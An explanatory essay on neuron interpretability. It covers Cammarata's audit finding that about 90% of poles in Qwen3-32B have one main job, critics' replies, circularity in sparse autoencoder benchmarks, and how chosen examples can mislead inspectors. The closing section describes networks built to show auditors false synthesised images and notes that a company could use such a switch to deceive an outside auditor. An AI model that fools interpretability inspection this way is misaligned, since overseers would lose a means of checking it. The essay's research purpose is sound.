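The figure that made the essay famous comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have a few minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says the results were similar for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and for both dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some.

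Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. By this estimate, 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained, which would be more than enough to include something important.

Cammarata puts little weight on the exact number. It depends on the layer, how densely connected the neuron's surroundings are, how weak an activation still counts, and what the inspector regards as one thing. For example, two closely related idioms in different languages could be counted as one thing or two. When he looked more closely at some sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were fairly small. He would have preferred to give no score, and added one because early readers "felt unanchored" without it. He asks readers to take it as a rough indication of what kind of object a network is, and warns against optimising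 it. The whole essay is labelled "a working hypothesis".

The category "one main job, often with small related offshoots" depends partly on his theory. The "iy" neuron could count as having one job, with "do it yourself" as an offshoot, but someone who had never heard of recursive generalization might count two or three jobs. The 90% figure therefore reflects both the neurons themselves and the assumption that offshoots belong to the job they grew from.

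### Four things that changed

The main counts of 2023 and 2026 have very little in common besides their subject:

| | Bricken and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-2 count | Cammarata's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One layer, 512 neurons | 307,000 neurons | About 1.6 million neurons |
| Unit judged | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Standard | Rubric from 0 to 14 | Description captures over half the variance | One main job, offshoots allowed |
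| Result | Median score of 0 | 1.7% pass | About 90% pass |

For image models, changes in the networks themselves are the best-established cause of the changed verdicts, based on evidence from the retrained InceptionV1. The evidence for language models is weaker. Qwen3-32B has more neurons than GPT-2, a gate on each neuron, and far more training, and any of these might make its neurons easier to interpret. Leiphone quotes Cammarata as saying that better models are generally easier to interpret. Measuring how much the networks contributed would require re-inspecting the 2023 models with 2026 tools.

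Such a rereading would also test his theory that a network with little room forms broad categories rather than mixing unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues' model had very little room, with 512 neurons for the whole of written language, yet its neurons didn't seem to represent broad categories. The Korean text and academic citations that excited one of them may share something that a rater in 2023 couldn't see, as the cat and the car may share a V. Or the neuron may have come to respond to them one after another, through intermediate steps that tracing its development would reveal. It may also be that small language models do mix unrelated things, and the results from image models don't apply to them. Bricken and colleagues' calculation, in which a lone neuron does better by covering two situations than one, shows that training can produce such mixtures without superposition.

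Better tools also matter. For 4e:55, the network is the same as in 2020, and only the method of inspecting it has changed. In language models, older tools mostly ignored the word that comes next, which made the John neuron and Cammarata's Titanic neuron look less coherent than they were. OpenAI's figure of 1.7% also partly reflected its tools, since a neuron could fail because GPT-4 described it badly or because no short phrase could convey exactly how strongly it would fire.

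The higher the threshold for activations, the more specific a neuron looks. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. If a rater sees examples drawn evenly from five equal ranges of activation, and only the highest range is purely about the Titanic, four fifths of the examples come from ranges that include related topics. If the rater sees only the highest range, the neuron seems to respond to nothing but the Titanic. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across activation ranges so that the top examples wouldn't make their results look better than they were. Cammarata objects to imposing one standard on all neurons, and thinks an inspector should go by the range of activation that each neuron has learned to use. Which of them is right depends on how much weak activations affect the model's output. If the effect is small, sampling evenly across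 the ranges makes neurons look less specific than they are in practice.

Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to raise the share that have one main job. A gated neuron that fires strongly positive for chess and strongly negative for tax law is one neuron with two unrelated jobs, or two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent of each other, then both poles would pass in only 81% of neurons, and some of these neurons would have two jobs. Counting poles is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream, but it means the 90% and the 1.7% are not directly comparable.

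The change in verdict is still real. A median of 0 means that the rater usually had no idea what a neuron was for, and would still have had none under a more lenient rubric. But only the image experiments change one thing at a time. For language models, all four causes changed together, so we cannot use the essay's percentages to separate improvement in the networks from improvement in the way people look at them.

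### The replies

The essay spread quickly, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called it an important moment in the history of science. Some headlines left out the qualifications on its numbers. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) stated in its headline that the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained, without mentioning poles or that the audits were preliminary. Leiphone's headline, which was about AI in general, said that 99% of neurons were clearly visible, but that figure is for the last layer of an image model.

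Specialists were less enthusiastic. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected several replies, which *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

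Potts was replying to an informal essay with preliminary numbers, so calling it a "hunch" is harsh but not absurd. The word fits the retraining experiments less well. Goodfire's companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, came out nearly four weeks later and measures several of the essay's claims about language models.

Cammarata's 90% describes how many poles are readable, while Hilton's 0.01% describes how much of a model's inner workings people understand. Someone could know what each of a million neurons responds to and still not know how they work together to produce an answer. Both figures can therefore be true if understanding a model means being able to explain its behaviour from its parts. Hilton's number is no more precise than Cammarata's, since nobody has an agreed unit for "inner workings". Nanda's more moderate reply also fits this reading. Even if neurons turn out to be the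 right parts, most of the work of explaining what a model does with them remains.

According to the same digest, Cammarata conceded some of this, saying that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point is a substantial concession because the superposition hypothesis was always about combinations, and an audit that examines one pole at a time cannot detect a feature that exists only in the joint activity of many neurons.

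Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, has a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells interpretability products and benefits when people believe that the insides of models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata was also overturning his own published results, which researchers usually dislike doing.

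A similar finding from another company is more reassuring than anything about his motives. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They too changed the rule for counting, so the John neuron passes by their standard no matter how unrelated the texts that make it fire are.

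## Why do benchmarks tend to assume the features they should recover?

Researchers who examined neuron 4e:55 in 2020 and 2026 disagreed about whether it detects cats and cars or a V shape. A benchmark can't simply settle the dispute, because nobody has a list of the network's true features to check against. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers therefore score sparse autoencoders on substitute measures.

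The designer of a benchmark has to choose a standard to score methods against. Some designers write a list of concepts and check whether a method finds them. Others build a network, or artificial activations, out of features they chose themselves. Still others score a property that they think the right features should have, such as sparsity. In each case, the designer has decided in advance what a feature is. A method built on the same assumption can then score well even if the network is organised differently, and a method that finds something the designer never thought of gets no credit for it. How much this circularity matters depends on the benchmark and on what one wants to conclude from the score.

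### One neuron, four concepts

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images. It contains 100 cats, 100 cars and 50 other V shapes, such as fox faces and jets of flame, and the remaining 750 images have no V in them. A neuron fires on all 250 V shapes and on nothing else. A common way to score the match between a neuron and a concept is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (images where the neuron fires and the concept is present) / (images where at least one of the two is true)

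| Concept | Both | At least one | IoU | On the designer's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 250 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Car | 100 | 250 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Cat or car | 200 | 250 | 0.80 | Only if the benchmark allows combinations |
| V shape | 250 | 250 | 1.00 | No |

Anyone who saw only the first two scores would call the neuron polysemantic, since it matches two unrelated things equally well and neither closely. Allowing combinations such as "cat or car" makes the mistake more convincing, because that combination's score of 0.80 looks like strong evidence of a mixture.

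A different dataset could make the same neuron seem purer than it is. Without the car images, the IoU with "cat" rises to 100/150, or 0.67, and the V detector looks like a slightly imprecise cat detector.

The evidence for the V is in the 50 images that match nothing on the list. They count as errors in the score, but an inspector would look at them and might notice what foxes and flames have in common. Adding "V shape" to the list afterwards and recomputing the score proves little, because any phrase that covers exactly the images on which the neuron fired will score 1.0. The inspector has to test the new concept on images they hadn't seen when they thought of it.

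### Lists of concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this calculation to image models. It uses images in which people have labelled about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the method finds the image regions where the activation is in its top 0.5% and computes the IoU of these regions with every labelled concept. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, the neuron gets that concept's label. This threshold is so low that the neuron in the example would easily qualify as a detector of cats or of cars.

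*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of benchmarks for language models, applied eight measurements to more than 200 SAEs. Several of these measurements start from labelled concepts, and the simplest is sparse probing. The researcher picks a concept, such as positive sentiment, and gathers texts with and without it. They find the k learned features whose average activations differ most between the two sets, train a simple classifier on these k activations, and report its accuracy on new texts. With k = 1, the test measures how well a single feature tracks the concept.

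We can apply the same test to neurons, using the 100 cat images from the example and 100 images drawn at random from the other 900. The neuron fires on 150 of those 900, so it should give about 17 false alarms among the 100, and a classifier that labels an image "cat" whenever the neuron fires will be right about 92% of the time. The same method works equally well for cars. The same neuron and labels therefore give a low score of 0.40 on one measure and a high score of 92% on another, and neither score indicates a V. The 92% correctly measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about cats, but it doesn't show that the neuron's job is to detect cats.

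SAEBench compares SAEs with a model's own units by probing both. The SAEs did significantly better than the units, which reached an accuracy of 0.65. But the units were entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the result is weak evidence about neurons.

Even a long list of labeled concepts covers few of an SAE's features. The most reliable measurement in Chanin's audit of SAEBench was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. If each dataset tests one concept and uses one feature, they cover at most 113 of the roughly 65,000 features in the SAE used to measure noise, or less than 0.2%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on labels cover only a fraction of an SAE's features and a small part of the concepts in a language model.

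A list also contains assumptions about how concepts should be divided. RAVEL, another test in the suite, measures whether a method can change one fact about a thing while leaving the others alone. The researcher encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, learns which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the altered encoding of Paris back into the model. Ideally, the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its inhabitants speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how well the others stay the same. This assumes that a model stores country and language separately. If a model instead works out the language from the country, moving Paris to Japan should also change the language, and a method that revealed this accurately would score lower.

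RAVEL is less circular than a pure matching test, however, because it measures what the model does after the change. The designer chooses the question, but the result, such as whether the model now places Paris in Japan, depends on the model.

The measure of feature absorption depends more heavily on the designer's view of which features an SAE should find. An SAE may have a feature that fires on 95% of the tokens starting with S but misses an apparently arbitrary 5%, because other features have taken over those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues count this as a fault. But if the network itself treats those tokens separately, the test penalises the SAE for describing the network correctly. Still, absorption is probably often an artefact of the method, because training rewards an SAE for using fewer active features, whatever the network does. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature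 and a "mammal" feature needs both to represent a pig. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it needs only one.

Karvonen and colleagues' tests assume that a model robustly represents spelling, professions and demographics. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on several tests. These SAEs nest small lists of features inside larger ones, so the first features have to work without the rest and tend to capture general concepts. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, their advantage on one of the main tests disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which probably doesn't represent the tested concepts robustly. That is plausible, but a low score alone cannot show whether the SAE missed a concept or the model never represented it.

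Steering benchmarks also depend on named concepts. Prompts in *AxBench* (2025) name a concept and ask a language model to write responses related to it. SAEs did poorly on this benchmark compared with simple baselines, which damaged their reputation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the SAEs' features with a supervised procedure, the SAEs came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that served as the reference. Part of the original failure therefore came from how people had picked and labelled the features. The better score shows that an SAE contains useful directions for concepts someone already has in mind, but not that it would have revealed to an inspector which concepts to look for.

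### Answers that someone built in

A designer can avoid the gaps in a list by building the answers into the thing to be explained. The table of three features in two neurons near the start is a small example. Tracr, a tool from DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what every part is for. InterpBench trains small transformers to follow a chosen circuit internally, which makes their weights more like those from ordinary training. FIND tests the interpreting model instead, by giving it functions to experiment on and comparing its descriptions with the known definitions. All of these allow exact scoring, but they don't show whether a network that nobody programmed has the same kind of parts.

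The largest test of this sort for SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), uses no network. It generates artificial activations by adding up the directions of planted features, just as an SAE rewrites real activations as a sum of directions. There are 16,384 planted directions in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features are much more common than others. Most features belong to trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal", in which a feature can fire only if the one above it does. The main score is the average similarity between learned and planted directions, after each learned direction is paired with a different planted one to make the total similarity as high as possible. A perfect match scores 1.

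The planted directions are random, so a method that read the 768 axes one at a time, as an inspector reads neurons, would do terribly. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.15 with any given axis. If the designers had planted 768 features, one on each axis, reading the axes would score a perfect 1 and an SAE could at best tie. Because the result depends on where the designers put the features, it can't show whether neurons or SAE features describe a real network better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't use the benchmark for that, since they built it to compare SAEs with each other.

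They call it a lower-bound test because the data have exactly the structure that SAEs are meant to find, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. None of the designs they tried was perfect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got a much worse result from simpler data. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs exactly the right number of features and the right level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a similar design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

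These failures are informative even for someone who doubts that real networks contain sparse linear features, because the SAEs failed on data built to contain such features. They aren't quite decisive, since real features might be easier to find than planted ones. TopK's 99.9% is less informative, because it is evidence that TopK can find sparse directions when they exist and are equally common, but not that a language model has them.

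Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their artificial data carry over to language models, because the data reproduce several things researchers already knew about SAEs. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct language model activations relatively poorly but do well on SAEBench. On the artificial data, they also reconstruct poorly but match the planted features best. This is evidence that the data capture something that makes one SAE differ from another, but it is weaker evidence that the networks fit the theory, because SAEs might behave the same way on activations that only roughly fit it.

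Each of the two benchmarks has also been used to check the other, and neither check involved a known feature of a trained network. In February 2026 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cited agreement with SAEBench as a reason to trust their artificial data. In May Chanin used the artificial data to find out which parts of SAEBench are reliable.

### Scores that need no answers

Many SAE papers skip the answers and report how well the SAE copies the original activations while using few features. The copying score is usually explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always giving the average. The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of features that are active at once. A third score, loss recovered, measures how much of the model's performance survives when the copy replaces the original:

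loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's ordinary prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when it runs on the copy, and L₀ is its loss when all the activations are set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95%.

That high score depends on how badly the model does when its activations are replaced with zeros. Compared with a milder form of ablation that raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would recover 1.6/2, or 80%. A researcher posting as leogao made this complaint in reply to Bushnaq, calling the numbers misleadingly big. Bushnaq's own complaint is that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because it takes most of a model's training to make the last small improvements. He adds that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

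These scores rest on the theory that a network's activations are sums of a few directions out of many. Neurons don't fit this theory. They reconstruct a layer's activations perfectly because they are the activations, but they would come last on sparsity even if only a handful of them mattered, because L0 counts every nonzero activation. A gated neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all 12,288 neurons in a layer of Qwen3-8B count as active on every token.

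An SAE can also score well without explaining anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reproduce every input perfectly with only one feature active at a time, by having a separate feature for each possible input.

The scores are also unreliable when the theory is true. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with equally common features, the SAE that found 3 of 3,200 features explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, the designs that recovered 7% to 9% of the features explained 71%. An SAE can often get close to the right total by adding up the wrong directions, because 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions can be combined in very many ways. The problem extends beyond artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values nearly match fully trained ones on several standard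 scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists other methods that yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

Some results also contradict the assumption that sparser is better. Researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200 active features, but in SAEBench, SAEs with more than 400 scored best on RAVEL and one other test of whether an SAE keeps concepts apart. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering. Someone who wants sparse features would therefore choose a different SAE from someone who wants separable ones. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their measurements into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary.

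### The case for looking first

Olah and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2020. They observed that researchers judged interpretability by benchmarks, borrowed from machine learning, or by user studies of whether explanations help people, borrowed from human-computer interaction. They proposed a third approach, borrowed from natural science, in which researchers treat the network like an organism, make claims about it, and look for observations that could prove those claims wrong. For example, anyone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

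They used the microscope as their example. By their account, it was neglected for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. Nobody could have ranked early microscopes by how many cells they found, because the concept of a cell came from looking through them.

Something similar happened in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a family of early neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These high-low frequency detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected them and were confused at first. A benchmark designer listing visual concepts beforehand would probably have included curves but left these out, and the neurons would then have received poor scores or misleading labels, like the V detector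 in the example.

Cammarata makes the same argument against much of the work that followed. He contrasts studying the network itself with starting "from a list of hypothesized features" and designing ever more sophisticated methods to extract them, usually while ignoring the original network. This criticism fits some of the work better than the rest. SAEs learn their features without a list of named concepts, which was part of their appeal, so the hypothesis in their case is about what form features take. But scoring SAEs by sparse probing or absorption does require a list of named concepts.

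In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn explain why scores are particularly hard to use in a young field. A single number is useful for choosing between a few well-understood hypotheses, such as two theories of gravity, but not for finding one that nobody has thought of. They give the example of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would have missed nuclear physics entirely. A precise measurement also doesn't help if it doesn't track the property of interest. They say this happened in their own group, when a change to SAE training looked promising by its summary statistics until the researchers inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

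Benchmark designers rely on inspection too. Karvonen and colleagues revised the absorption measure because they had found, by manual inspection, cases the earlier version missed. They also concede that their scores may not capture what researchers learn by studying features by hand.

But inspectors also rely on a list, made up of the concepts they can think of and have words for. If Cammarata's later reading of 4e:55 is right, the inspectors of 2020 made the same mistake as someone who builds a benchmark that includes "cat" and "car" but not "V shape", even though they looked carefully, had good tools, and were unusually open to strange features.

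Olah and Jermyn suggest telling real findings from imaginary ones by looking for a pattern too complex and striking to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Hooke's cells pass this test, and so do the curve-shaped weights between curve detectors. The test is good for establishing that something is there, but it doesn't reliably identify what it is. For example, the synthesised images for 4e:55 were full of structure, yet people interpreted them in two incompatible ways.

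The structure can also come from the input. Olah and Jermyn warn that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, look richly structured mostly because the original image is. A neuron's top-activating examples have a similar weakness, since fifty articles about chess have a lot in common whatever the neuron is responding to. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

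### What benchmarks are still good for

The best defence of benchmarks is that they make methods comparable and have repeatedly shown that popular ones work less well than people thought. AxBench, for example, made it hard to keep assuming that SAEs were good at steering. Without a shared test, each research group can show its most impressive neurons or features, and readers can't tell how the same method would do on someone else's examples. A shared test also helps little-known groups, because a method that wins on a public benchmark is harder to ignore than a collection of interesting anecdotes.

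Benchmarks can also expose other benchmarks. Chanin's audit looked closely at two tests in SAEBench that remove features and watch what happens to a classifier:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on skewed data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. The researcher removes the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
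- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the classifiers for the others.

Both tests are meant to measure whether an SAE keeps concepts apart, but they have flaws that can be seen without knowing the network's true features. When Chanin ran TPP five times on the same SAE, removing 50 features and changing only the random seed, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to mean anything. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

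Chanin also tried the tests on planted features, using an ideal SAE built with those features. At its usual setting, SCR ranked this ideal SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did much better. With one feature per concept, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the planted ones. So a test based on a list can track something beyond the list, at least in artificial data. But with 16 features per concept, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, so the scores barely distinguished between SAEs whose actual match with the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

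In the same audit, the measurements gave broadly similar rankings of SAEs with very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For variants of one design, the average was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Since researchers mostly compare variants, many published improvements may be smaller than the tests can detect.

Inspection has no comparable figures. Cammarata reported 90% without estimating how much that number would change if someone else did the audit. An inspector who sees an odd case can at least revise the rule for what counts as one job, whereas a benchmark has to keep its rules fixed so that its scores remain comparable. That flexibility is useful for discovery, but it also makes it easy to broaden a concept until it fits the neuron.

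The circularity is therefore most serious when the dispute is about what kind of thing a feature is, because the benchmark designer's choice then largely determines the result. Data with random planted directions can't show whether neurons or SAE features are the better units, and neither can a strict count of active units. A fixed list of concepts can't show what share of neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with one unlisted meaning looks the same as a neuron with several listed ones.

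The circularity is only partial when the competing methods share the benchmark's assumption, as two SAEs do, or when a method fails under conditions chosen to suit it. It is also weaker when the score depends on the model's behaviour, as in the part of RAVEL that checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan. Practical tasks with known outcomes reduce it further, because they test whether a neuron's description helps someone do something, whether or not it names a true feature.

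A benchmark with a list could also be less circular if it reported what the list fails to explain. In the example, cats and cars account for 200 of the neuron's 250 firings, which leaves 20% unexplained. An inspector can't tell from an IoU of 0.40 where to look next, but could open a folder of the other 50 images, propose "V shape", and have the benchmark score the proposal on fresh images. The list would still reflect what people can think of, but it could grow when a neuron responded to something not on it.

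## How can the examples an inspector sees mislead?

An inspector who opens a folder of unexplained images may find the concept that a benchmark left out, but only if the folder is representative. Its contents depend on the choice of dataset and on the design of the viewer, which displays only a small part of that dataset. Since 2020, several groups have tested how these choices affect the evidence and found that a description can fit every displayed image and still be wrong about the neuron.

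### One neuron, three corpora

The best-known case is neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that most strongly activated it in three corpora. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about what a song meant. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. An inspector using any one of these corpora would have arrived at a clear description of the neuron, but the three descriptions have nothing obvious in common.

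To find out how common this was, the researchers added a second sample of Wikipedia and asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, a mixture of all the neurons with random weights. The rest were ten random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which sets these were. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from neurons, 82% of the 33 sets from random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

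The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so the patterns they did see were mostly real. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's corpus from its activations. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. That topic changes with the region, so it doesn't tell us what the direction itself means.

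Some directions did keep a meaning in all four corpora. The researchers sorted each corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. In a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, but less than a tenth of the share found in a single corpus.

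Shone and Dunlap list explanations that change with the dataset as one reason researchers moved away from neurons. But the "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces at a marker standing for the whole sentence, not MLP neurons. These entries don't form a privileged basis, so random directions unsurprisingly did equally well. The warning about corpora probably applies to MLP neurons too, since any ranking will pick out whatever is extreme in the corpus used, but the experiment doesn't show how badly they are affected.

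Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora, but pooling them doesn't work well. When they compared the top-ten activations from two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten from one corpus were stronger than all ten from the other, so a pooled top-ten list would have hidden the second corpus. An inspector has to rank each corpus separately, and then decide whether three different lists mean the neuron has three jobs or one job that looks different in questions, encyclopedias and novels. More examples of the same kind won't settle that, so the inspector has to write test sentences that separate the possibilities, such as a question about a song that also begins with a date.

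### Below the top of the ranking

Even within one dataset, the top examples are a tiny sample. MILAN, an automatic method for describing neurons in image models, uses the 15 images, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect such a sample covers. They switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of the average neuron's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, the top 2% for 10%, and the top 10% for 31%.

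The 15 strongest images matter more than eight times as much as the average image, but they are too few to make up much of the total effect. The measure may exaggerate the importance of the rest because it adds up changes whether they help or harm, so many small disturbances can produce a large total. In language models, Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Even so, a viewer might show only twenty of the 300 million tokens in the top 3% of a 10-billion-token corpus.

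Images that activate a neuron less strongly often look different from its top examples. Oikarinen and Weng's neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced another automatic method for describing neurons, sampled images from different parts of the ranking for the most interpretable neurons of two networks. The descriptions mostly fitted the top 0.1% of images, but the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts.

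This doesn't always mean that the neuron has a second job. The following invented example has two neurons, A and B, which rank 50,000 images in the same order:

| Part of the ranking | Images | Images with snow | Typical activation of A | Typical activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 50 | 48 (96%) | 9 | 9 |
| Next 0.9% | 450 | 90 (20%) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Next 4% | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 0 | 3 |

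For both neurons, "snow" fits 96% of the top 0.1% of images but only 8% of the top 5%. Neuron A has almost stopped firing by the 5% mark. If we multiply each activation by the number of images, snow accounts for 89% of A's output in these rows but only 12% of B's. So "snow" describes A well and B badly, although a viewer that shows only the ranking would display identical images for both.

A dataset can also have too few images of what a neuron detects. *CLIP-Dissect* points out that its data contain few images of each high-level concept. If a dataset of 50,000 images has 50 of snowmobiles, those 50 will fill only the top 0.1% for a perfect snowmobile detector, and the other 450 images in the top 1% will have to show something else. An inspector can reduce this problem by setting ranges as fractions of the strongest activation instead of percentiles. But fractions depend on the single strongest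 example, so one outlier can make all the others look weak. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about.

Examples from the middle of a unit's activation range can also be more consistent in topic than those from the top. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined units of Llama-3.2-3B on news articles. One unit's middle range contained stories about microprocessors. Its upper range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and its lower range included a story about genetically altered marathon racers. Someone who read only the top examples would have missed the clearest part. These units, like BERT's, are entries of a layer's hidden state rather than MLP neurons. The dataset also has only four labelled topics, and the ranges might look less distinct with finer labels.

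The remedy is to sample across the whole range, but the description then becomes longer and harder to use. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each separately. Oikarinen and Weng object that this produces 15 concepts per neuron, which interact in complicated ways. Their own method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts. For the snow neuron, the sum begins

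activation ≈ 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that thing. The sum covers the whole range in one line, but it can include only concepts that someone put on a list. It also can't say whether a weak response to dogs is a second job or a side effect of detecting sleds, which often have dogs in front of them. To find out, an inspector would need pictures of dogs indoors and of sleds without dogs.

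### Images made to order

An image synthesised to excite a neuron doesn't depend on which photographs a dataset contains, but it reflects how the neuron behaves at its most extreme activations, often far beyond those any photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that exploit this difference between synthesised images and photographs.

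Researchers gave one version of InceptionV1 a unit that responded to photographs in the same way as the network's feather unit. But when they synthesised an image to excite the new unit, they got a donut. They had trained another unit to tell photographs from synthesised images, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. This unit passed on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for synthesised images. The researchers could do the same for every unit in the last layer, which lowered the network's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

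Their second trick, which needed no such classifier, was to add units to a layer of ResNet-50. These units stayed inactive unless the activation exceeded the highest value that photographs had produced. All 512 units in the layer then yielded nearly the same synthesised image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Ordinary training is unlikely to build such a switch, though a company could add one to deceive an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested the unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised images for its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, and compared how the network processed these images and real photographs. If a synthesised cat shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for synthesised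 images were only about as similar to those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

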